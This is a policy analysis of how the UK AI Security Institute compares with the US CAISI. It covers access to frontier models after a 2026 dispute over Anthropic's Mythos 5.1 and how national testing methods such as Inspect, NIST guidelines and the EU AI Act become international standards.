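AISI's access had looked secure until that month. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that AISI was already receiving recent core frontier models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

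Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the first Mythos. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the model as having relaxed safeguards. About a week after the launch, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model to test but AISI had not. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper also said British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported a fear in Britain that frontier reviews would become "the sole province of Washington".

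AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne's Commons committee, quoted in The Tribune, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee's request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

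De Zoete's letter gives no reason for Anthropic's decision, and Anthropic has not given one either. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to more partners at home and abroad. This suggests that officials had some say in who received the model, but it does not show that they told Anthropic to leave AISI out.

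Like AISI, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1. On 10 September a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic had first proposed access for ENISA in late May. The US export controls of June then shut the agency out, while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

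OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office cited this test when journalists asked about Anthropic. If the White House already had a rule against early British testing, either the rule did not apply to Astra or American officials had finished with the model first.

### The White House request and its reversal

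On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from Sean Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director.

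Politico relied on two unnamed sources, whom CNA describes as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not respond to Bloomberg. The request is therefore well sourced, but no named official of either government has confirmed it. Reuters noted in October that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

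The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because whoever gets it first can start repairs first. The argument is weaker for models already sold to the public, since attackers can buy them too.

The same official claimed that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If the policy was to keep AISI out until launch, that claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier tests of Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra. The tests are more consistent with the claim if American officials went first and finished in time for AISI to test before launch. A short American review would do AISI little harm, but an open-ended one would leave it testing models that customers were already using.

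The request was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI and a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". MPs had warned of this kind of dependence in July, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* reported that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology.

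On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times carried the Reuters story as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had received no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK".

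Narayan confirmed part of this the next day, announcing that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited several weeks of talks with Washington and the laboratories, some at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. But the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model does not prove that the other two had resumed providing access. Narayan told reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

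AISI's results of 1 December are better evidence about access to OpenAI's models, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards on the Zero Energy range, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed that AISI received Mythos 5.1.

### Four kinds of parity

Parity between AISI and CAISI can mean equal access, legal status, resources or influence, and the two institutes rank differently on each. AISI is weaker on access, but the autumn's events are often taken to show that it is weaker overall.

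CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have nearly equal legal status. Neither has a founding statute or can compel a developer to cooperate. CAISI's legal basis is slightly stronger because Congress has set out the functions of its parent agency, NIST, in law. If Congress passed a bill codifying CAISI and Parliament did nothing, CAISI would clearly have the stronger legal status.

AISI's budget is six to eight times as large as CAISI's. The Next Web reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judges AISI to have more overall capacity. CAISI can borrow experts and laboratories from the rest of the US government, which partly makes up for its smaller size. It has been less able to make up for the lack of a permanent director. The Associated Press reported in November that it still did not have one.

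The US government has priority in access to American models. CAISI has announced agreements with five developers, and no developer is known to have withheld a model from it on another government's advice. But the September request reportedly put "US authorities" ahead of AISI without naming CAISI, so the advantage may belong as much to the National Security Agency or the White House as to CAISI. The terms of access also matter, because a tester that received a model earlier but on worse terms might learn less. AISI has had access to models without safeguards and enough computing power to run them for many hours.

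Which institute has more influence depends on the audience. CAISI is closer to American decisions about when a model can go on sale, while AISI seems to have done more to change the models' safeguards and has a larger audience abroad. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research and good practice in evaluation. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* argues that governments do not want to depend on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments. CAISI cannot offer them an alternative while it publishes nothing.

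A gain on one of these measures can mean a loss on another. For example, Parliament could raise AISI's legal status by giving it compulsory powers, and Washington could respond by restricting AISI's access. Mythos 5.1 is a good test of how much such powers would have helped.

### If AISI had had a right to demand Mythos 5.1

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the episode that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth", and he called for mandatory testing. But even if Parliament had already given AISI a right to demand any frontier model, that right might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations in September 2026 and whose weights it presumably kept in the United States.

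The right would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 if the law covered only models offered to British users. To cover it, Parliament would have had to place the duty on the company, so that any company selling one frontier model in Britain had to submit all its frontier models, wherever they were sold. Anthropic sells other models in Britain and employs a head of UK and Ireland, so AISI would at least have had someone to send its demand to.

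If Anthropic had refused, the British government's strongest lawful response would have been to bar it from selling Claude in Britain until AISI had the model. Anthropic would have lost revenue, but British businesses and public bodies would have lost tools they relied on, including some they used to defend their networks. They could not easily have avoided this by switching to OpenAI, which had received the same request from the White House. LabourList's *Five science and tech priorities for the new government* (2026) argues for enough domestic computing power and skill to give Britain "genuine choices". Having those choices would make a threat to close the market more believable.

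Britain has already had one dispute of this type. In early 2025 the Home Office used existing surveillance law to order Apple to provide a way into customers' encrypted cloud backups. Apple did not comply, and instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. The American government objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Later reports described a new order limited to British users' data. Unlike the Apple order, a model test would not threaten the privacy of anyone's messages. Still, Britain's use of an undoubted legal power led Apple to withdraw a feature and brought pressure from Washington.

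US export law would have been a harder obstacle. Britain had benefited from looser American export rules since 2024 under AUKUS, its defence partnership with the United States and Australia. But the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic, discussed in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, made no general exception for allies. If the department had sent a similar letter about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties in the United States by obeying AISI. English courts can order a company to hand over evidence even where foreign law forbids it, after weighing how likely prosecution is. Almost any American company would accept a British fine to avoid an American prosecution.

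The department can also make exceptions. Two weeks after the June directive, it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported. A British tester could be added to such a list, but only if American officials agreed.

In September, however, the White House seems only to have made a request, and this is where a British statute would have helped most. Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the White House that British law required them to share their models and that no American law forbade it. Officials would then have had to back down or issue a formal order, which they would have had to justify and a company could have challenged in court. But this advantage might not have lasted long, since the department took only a day or so to act in June.

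Washington could also have retaliated in other areas. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Britain buys most of its advanced AI chips from American firms. Even CAISI might have taken the other side, because its tasks include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

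AISI could still have used the right to get information from Anthropic's staff in Britain, such as the company's own test results for Mythos 5.1. A recent dispute suggests that this would not have been easy either. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a report on AI research at Anthropic. The Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version, but the company declined because the hidden passages were commercially sensitive. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy within a week. His committee has formal powers to call for papers, but the letter only makes a request.

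The right would therefore have been most useful for models that companies held in Britain or already sold there. It would have been least useful for a restricted model like Mythos 5.1, even though the models that developers restrict most tightly are often the ones a government most needs to understand.

### Whether a statute for CAISI alone would make AISI the junior partner

H.R. 9363, the main House bill to write CAISI into law, is unlikely to make AISI look like the junior partner, even if Parliament leaves AISI as it is. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and give its director a place in some White House discussions, but developers could still refuse CAISI access to their models. Even at the $20 million a year that the bill authorises, CAISI would have about a quarter of AISI's budget.

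The White House request also put AISI second in line, even though CAISI had no statute at the time. This worked because the developers were American and wanted to stay on good terms with their government, neither of which an act of Parliament would have changed.

A stronger American law, such as the SAFE AI draft, could leave AISI with less access to models than its American counterpart, even if AISI kept its larger budget. The draft would place evaluators inside the laboratories, where they could study a model for months before AISI saw it. Developers might then see less need for a second round of tests.

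Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks the decline has already begun. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". His account of American motives fits the September request well. The reversal a few weeks later counts against his timetable, though one reversal does not show that the next administration, or even this one, will continue to allow AISI access.

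Developers have their own reasons to keep AISI involved. Narayan told Parliament in March that its testing had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As a minister, he has an interest in praising his own institute, but the companies also credit AISI with such findings in their system cards. The testing is free, and a fault that AISI finds before launch costs the developer less than one that a hacker or competitor finds afterwards. A second government's test may also reassure foreign customers who do not trust a classified American one.

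In October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic went further before Byrne's committee. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told MPs that if AISI or a British intelligence agency reported a danger, the company would check it at once and could halt a model's training or release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if it received convincing evidence. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports their caveat that they do not always control a model that another company hosts. The companies would decide what counted as convincing, and AISI cannot produce evidence about a model it has never had access to.

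Expertise and developers' self-interest therefore protect AISI's position well in ordinary times, but much less when the White House asks a company to hold a model back. The company would then gain little from a British test compared with what it would lose in a quarrel with Washington. Only an agreement with the American government could deal with that problem directly.

### Allied testers in American law

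No current US bill is known to give an allied government's testers a right of access to American models. The 2024 version of the Young–Cantwell bill proposed a coalition of like-minded governments on AI standards, but did not include access to unreleased models. FRONTIER relies on private verification organisations, so a British government unit would not qualify. SAFE AI and the American AI Security Act would assign the testing to American officials.

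The executive branch has offered no public guarantee either. The June order does not reserve a place for AISI among the "trusted partners" who get early access. The testing framework that CBS News reported on in September is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how it treats foreign testers. On 3 December administration officials and the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on dates for hiring external auditors and convening board committees. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no role for an allied institute.

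Congress has solved similar problems before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped develop the wartime bomb. In 1958 Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapons information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own weapons, and the two countries signed a defence agreement that July. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, so it had something to offer in return.

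A closer model is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets the United States sign agreements with foreign governments on access to electronic data. Under the agreement with Britain, in force since October 2022, British investigators can send certain orders straight to American technology companies, which may comply without breaking American privacy law. American investigators have the same right in Britain. For these orders, the agreement removes the kind of conflict between the two countries' laws that would make a British demand for Mythos 5.1 hard to enforce.

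Congress could add a similar clause to a CAISI bill, letting the Commerce Department recognise an allied institute that met American security standards and exempt models shared with it from export controls. To prevent a repeat of September, the clause would also need a deadline for the American review, after which the developer could send the model to the institute unless officials gave written reasons not to. In return, Britain could guarantee CAISI access to models that Google DeepMind develops in London and to AISI's test methods and results.

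A British statute could make AISI a safer partner for American officials, though its supporters usually give a different reason for wanting one. Before Congress trusted an allied institute with unreleased models, it would probably want legal duties of secrecy, penalties for leaks and a stable body to deal with. Parliament could provide all of these without giving AISI any power over developers.

Burnham wants countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is taking evidence on a global convention. Either agreement could include access for testers, but a text that many governments must accept is likely to be vague on a subject this sensitive, and Trump has already rejected worldwide regulation.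 A bilateral clause would require much less of him, because American officials would still test every model first and would only have to finish by a fixed date.

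## How a country's tests become the standard

An agreement on access would settle which government tests a model first, but not whose testing methods other countries, auditors and developers use. A government can influence which methods they use without having any power over a developer.

People use "standard" to mean several things. A test method is a procedure, such as running each task five times and averaging the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like DualChem's 600 chemistry questions. A voluntary guideline is published advice that nobody has to follow. A formal technical standard is a document that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has adopted after drafts, comments and votes. Following it is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A legal requirement is a rule that carries a penalty for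 breaking it.

A rule can pass through several of these stages without changing much. In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for makers of internet-connected household devices. Its first guideline was to stop shipping every unit with the same default password. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020, which Singapore then used in its labelling scheme for smart devices. Parliament passed an act in 2022, and since April 2024 it has been illegal to sell such a device in Britain with a universal default password. A manufacturer that breaks the rule can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

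### How a national practice spreads

Developers sometimes choose to take a government test. NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades, using images the developers have never seen, and publishes the results. For a 2019 report on whether such software made more errors with some demographic groups than with others, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Chinese and Russian firms submitted software too, though no law required them to. A good result helps a company sell its product, and few customers could run the test themselves.

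Government purchasing is a stronger incentive. In 1994 NIST issued a standard for the hardware and software modules that encrypt data. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information are required by law to use modules that an accredited laboratory has tested against the standard. Companies that want federal customers therefore pay for the test, without NIST needing any power over them. NIST and its Canadian partner have issued thousands of certificates. ISO based its own standard on NIST's in 2006, and in 2019 NIST adopted the ISO text in place of its own.

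A government can also take its text to a formal standards body. In January 2025 Britain published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI, and ETSI issued a specification based on it that April. The science department and the NCSC led this work, so AISI was not the main route for British influence over standards, even in AISI's own field.

Neither institute votes at ISO, where each country has one member. The American National Standards Institute, a private body, represents the United States, and the British Standards Institution represents the UK. A draft normally passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CAISI and AISI can supply drafts and experts, but they have to persuade other countries' delegates. An adopted standard affects trade, because World Trade Organization rules generally require members to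 base technical regulations on relevant international standards.

### What American state laws defer to

Legislators can give a guideline legal effect by citing it. Texas did this in an AI act that took effect in January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST could change what companies must do to qualify without a vote in Texas. A foreign framework could also qualify if it was widely enough recognised.

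California's frontier safety law of 2025 defers less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. Developers choose which ones, so they could rely on guidance from CAISI, AISI or both. State officials may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead. The law does not allow this for a foreign government's reporting rule.

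OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), expects the state laws to converge. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, he writes that California set the core disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification. He argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. If states do this, they will need a federal method to refer to, and NIST is the most likely source.

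### NIST's standards work and CAISI's part in it

In 1996 Congress told federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical, and gave NIST the job of coordinating this. NIST therefore influences standards mainly by doing research, writing drafts and bringing companies together. CAISI similarly has the task of helping industry develop voluntary standards.

In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers AI systems that act on a user's behalf. According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative has three priorities: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The research covers problems such as how a bank can tell whose agent is using its website and what that agent is allowed to do. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and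 on identity by 2 April. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page gives "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as one of the aims.

The initiative does not appear to have produced a formal standard by early December. Developers have moved faster. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. CAISI did not cause such protocols to spread, but it could still help make them more secure.

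CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, could matter more. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that the two signed a memorandum in March 2026 to support USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare AI tools. CAISI is to supply ways to measure how the tools perform in agencies' own work, guidelines for assessing them before deployment, and methods for checking them afterwards.

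This resembles the start of the encryption programme, except that nothing announced so far requires an agency to use CAISI's methods or to reject a product that does badly. There is also no public evidence that a purchase has depended on those methods. Agencies could make a CAISI-style evaluation a condition of their contracts without any new power over developers.

NIST also launched an evaluation platform in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which follows the approach of the face recognition tests. NIST keeps the test data secret so that nobody can train on it, and scores each model with the same metrics. NIST (2026) tells model providers that they will learn how their models compare with others on the same data. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes participation as voluntary.

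NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists three initial tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE does not yet test for frontier risks. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, runs the platform, according to NIST's road map (2026). If AITE became the usual way to compare models, it would strengthen NIST's reputation for measurement but do little for CAISI's authority on dangerous capabilities.

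Much of NIST's standards work would continue without CAISI. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which manages AITE, has its own AI programme. On a page updated on 30 September, NIST lists "global standards leadership" among that programme's main areas and invites comments on another draft framework for evaluating AI systems. CAISI's silence about its results is still a handicap, because without them other testers cannot judge how well its methods work on frontier models.

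### Inspect and AISI's published methods

AISI's clearest success has been Inspect, an open-source software toolkit for testing models, which it released in May 2024. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them, and a way to score the answers. The software runs the test and logs each step. The researcher can then run the same test on another company's model, and another team can repeat it.

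A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI said the collection was meant partly to address the lack of "shared standards of measurement", and included most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report. This made it easier for everyone to run existing tests in the same way, which probably helped more than asking them to adopt new ones.

Two leading evaluators use Inspect. AISI quotes a member of METR's technical staff who calls it "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". AISI also says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and that more than 240 people have contributed to its code.

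This is AISI's own account, and it does not list any frontier developer as a user. But METR and Apollo test models for frontier developers, so some results in system cards were probably produced with software AISI created.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also warned that Apollo would have less control over basic design decisions, and that a general toolkit might be less efficient than one built for its own needs. In the worst case, it said, these differences could significantly slow Apollo's work. Apollo moved to Inspect despite these reservations, which is better evidence of Inspect's quality than praise from a user with no alternative.

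Shared software gives AISI influence over how testers record and compare results, but not over how dangerous a capability must be before a developer should hold a model back. Because the code is open, users could keep using it if a future government closed AISI, and could also develop it in ways AISI disliked.

In 2026 AISI followed Inspect with an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure that supports testing. It covers how to isolate a dangerous model, control the cost of using commercial models, and find enough computing power to run the largest open models. AISI suggests that organisations could use it to build "their own AISI".

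### The international network

In December 2025 the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain had become Network Coordinator, a role in which it helps to shape the network's work. There is no sign that another member has since taken over.

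The US government describes the network differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding it in 2024. It also says that the members' preliminary consensus on automated testing reflects much of CAISI's own work, including the draft guideline NIST AI 800-2, and that CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

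The network's first joint guidance, published in July 2026, reflects both countries' work. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on NIST AI 800-2 and refers to it throughout. But it uses AISI's term "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation", draws on AISI's protocol for doing it, and recommends Inspect alongside Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit. Its guidance on analysing test logs relies on a joint paper by AISI and CAISI.

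Capability elicitation means finding the prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. Testers can overstate a model's ability if they adjust the prompts until it does well on particular questions, then report the score on those same questions. The guidance therefore divides a benchmark into three separate sets. With 200 questions, testers might use 5 for early experiments, 145 to adjust their prompts and settings, and 50 for the final score. They should not look at those 50 until the adjustments are complete.

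The guidance the members have agreed on covers the easier part of the subject, tests that software can grade automatically, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and most of the special problems of testing agents. It therefore largely excludes AISI's cyber ranges. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members, who met in Seoul that summer, will next focus particularly on agents.

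### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union (EU) has the legal force that both institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The maximum fine for these providers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

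*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That may overstate the Commission's power, since the Act attaches a provider's duties mainly to placing a model on the EU market. The power is clearest for models already on sale there. It did not give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5.1.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, probably on the 24th. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday. The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and independent evaluations. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not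 published summaries of their training data.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act. It had apparently not done so by early December, although in November Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The legal force of the EU's AI Act has already affected what companies promise. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Most leading American developers have therefore accepted a European description of how they should manage risk.

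The effect on test methods is much weaker. The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (another team can obtain it). A developer still needs a method that meets these criteria. The network's guidance mentions them in a footnote, but most of its practical advice comes from NIST and AISI. A company could plausibly use American guidance and British software to satisfy European law.

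Europe may not always rely on other countries' methods. The AI Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will support its work. If the Commission evaluated a major model and published its method, other developers would prepare for the same test. The threat of a fine, which neither the US nor the UK body can make, would give them a reason to take even a mediocre method seriously.

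Political pressure may make the Commission cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

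### The contest over global standards

OpenAI wants American rules to become the basis for other countries' rules. Its June blueprint called for a stronger role for CAISI. Building on that in July, Lehane described state and federal efforts as the foundation of a "US-led global framework". He also quoted Sam Altman's proposal for an American-led forum that would set accepted standards and analyse risks impartially. The forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

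Under this last condition, a country that depended on American models would have to accept the forum's rules or risk losing access, even if it had never voted for them. One set of tests would reduce duplicated work and could reach countries with no institute of their own. But a forum led by the government of the country where most of the companies are based would struggle to convince others that its analysis was impartial. OpenAI would also benefit if its own government wrote the rules its foreign competitors had to follow.

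The Trump administration has similar ambitions but relies more on sales. On its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site, the White House claims that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards", and lists standards among American exports, alongside chips and models. A NIST presentation (2026) gives CAISI the related task of shaping the international environment to support adoption of American AI.

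Trump's dismissal of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" is therefore consistent with his administration's policy. He objects to rules that would bind American companies, but not to other countries adopting American specifications, which can spread with the products without a treaty.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate bill to write CAISI into law, takes a more cooperative approach. MeriTalk reports that the bill would create a coalition with American allies to work on global standards and joint research. China could join only if it met specific trade conditions, and entities controlled by foreign adversaries could not use NIST's resources. A smaller group might agree faster, but a standard written without Chinese experts might not pass at ISO, where China is a member, or influence Chinese developers.

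Andy Burnham's "single set of global principles and standards" is the most inclusive and least specific of these aims. Business Standard reports that he presented Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. Countries can sign principles without agreeing on a test. If Burnham wants common standards as well, the network's technical guidance is a more promising start than another declaration, because testers in Nairobi or Seoul can follow it. Uuk reported in November that Brussels was also considering a global agreement after the American midterm elections.

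### Whether statutory status decides

The methods of CAISI and AISI are closer to being the reference than the Commission's, although the Commission has stronger legal status and neither institute has a founding statute. The network, which includes the EU, built its guidance on an American draft and recommended British software.

Law still matters a great deal at a later stage, but it need not be the law that created the testing body. NIST's encryption standard spread because federal agencies had to buy tested products, and the British password rule gained a penalty because Parliament imposed a duty on manufacturers. H.R. 9363, the House bill to codify CAISI, would create no comparable duty. Requiring agencies to buy only models evaluated by CAISI's methods would do more than the bill to spread those methods, even if CAISI still existed by executive decision.

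A government's jurisdiction over developers based in its country explains other outcomes better. It gave the US government first access to new models in September, and Altman's forum would depend on it. But it cannot explain why METR, an American organisation, uses British software, or why foreign companies sent face recognition algorithms to NIST.

The size of a market matters when a government is willing to close it to products that fail a test. Europe's market gave developers a reason to sign the Code, and federal spending made it worth paying to meet the encryption standard. But Britain's password code spread from a fairly small market, through a standards body and Singapore's voluntary labels. Trump's claim that the largest ecosystem sets the standards fits the Model Context Protocol better than Inspect.

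Technical quality best explains Inspect's adoption. Apollo compared it with its own framework and switched, though no law or contract required it to. Quality depends partly on money, and AISI has far more to spend on maintaining software than CAISI. But CAISI wrote a guideline that ten members used as a starting point, so a body with a small budget can be influential when the work is mainly writing and persuasion.

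Early access gives testers experience that others lack. CAISI's work on unreleased models probably improved its guideline, but that work cannot improve anyone else's tests unless CAISI shares the results. Access should matter more as the network turns to agents, because a cyber range that has never been tested with the strongest models may be too easy for them.

These cases are too few and too different from one another to show how much each factor contributes. More evidence should come from the outside auditors whom the signatories of the White House accord are due to hire by 31 December. The auditors will need a method immediately, and the accord does not require them to choose an American one.
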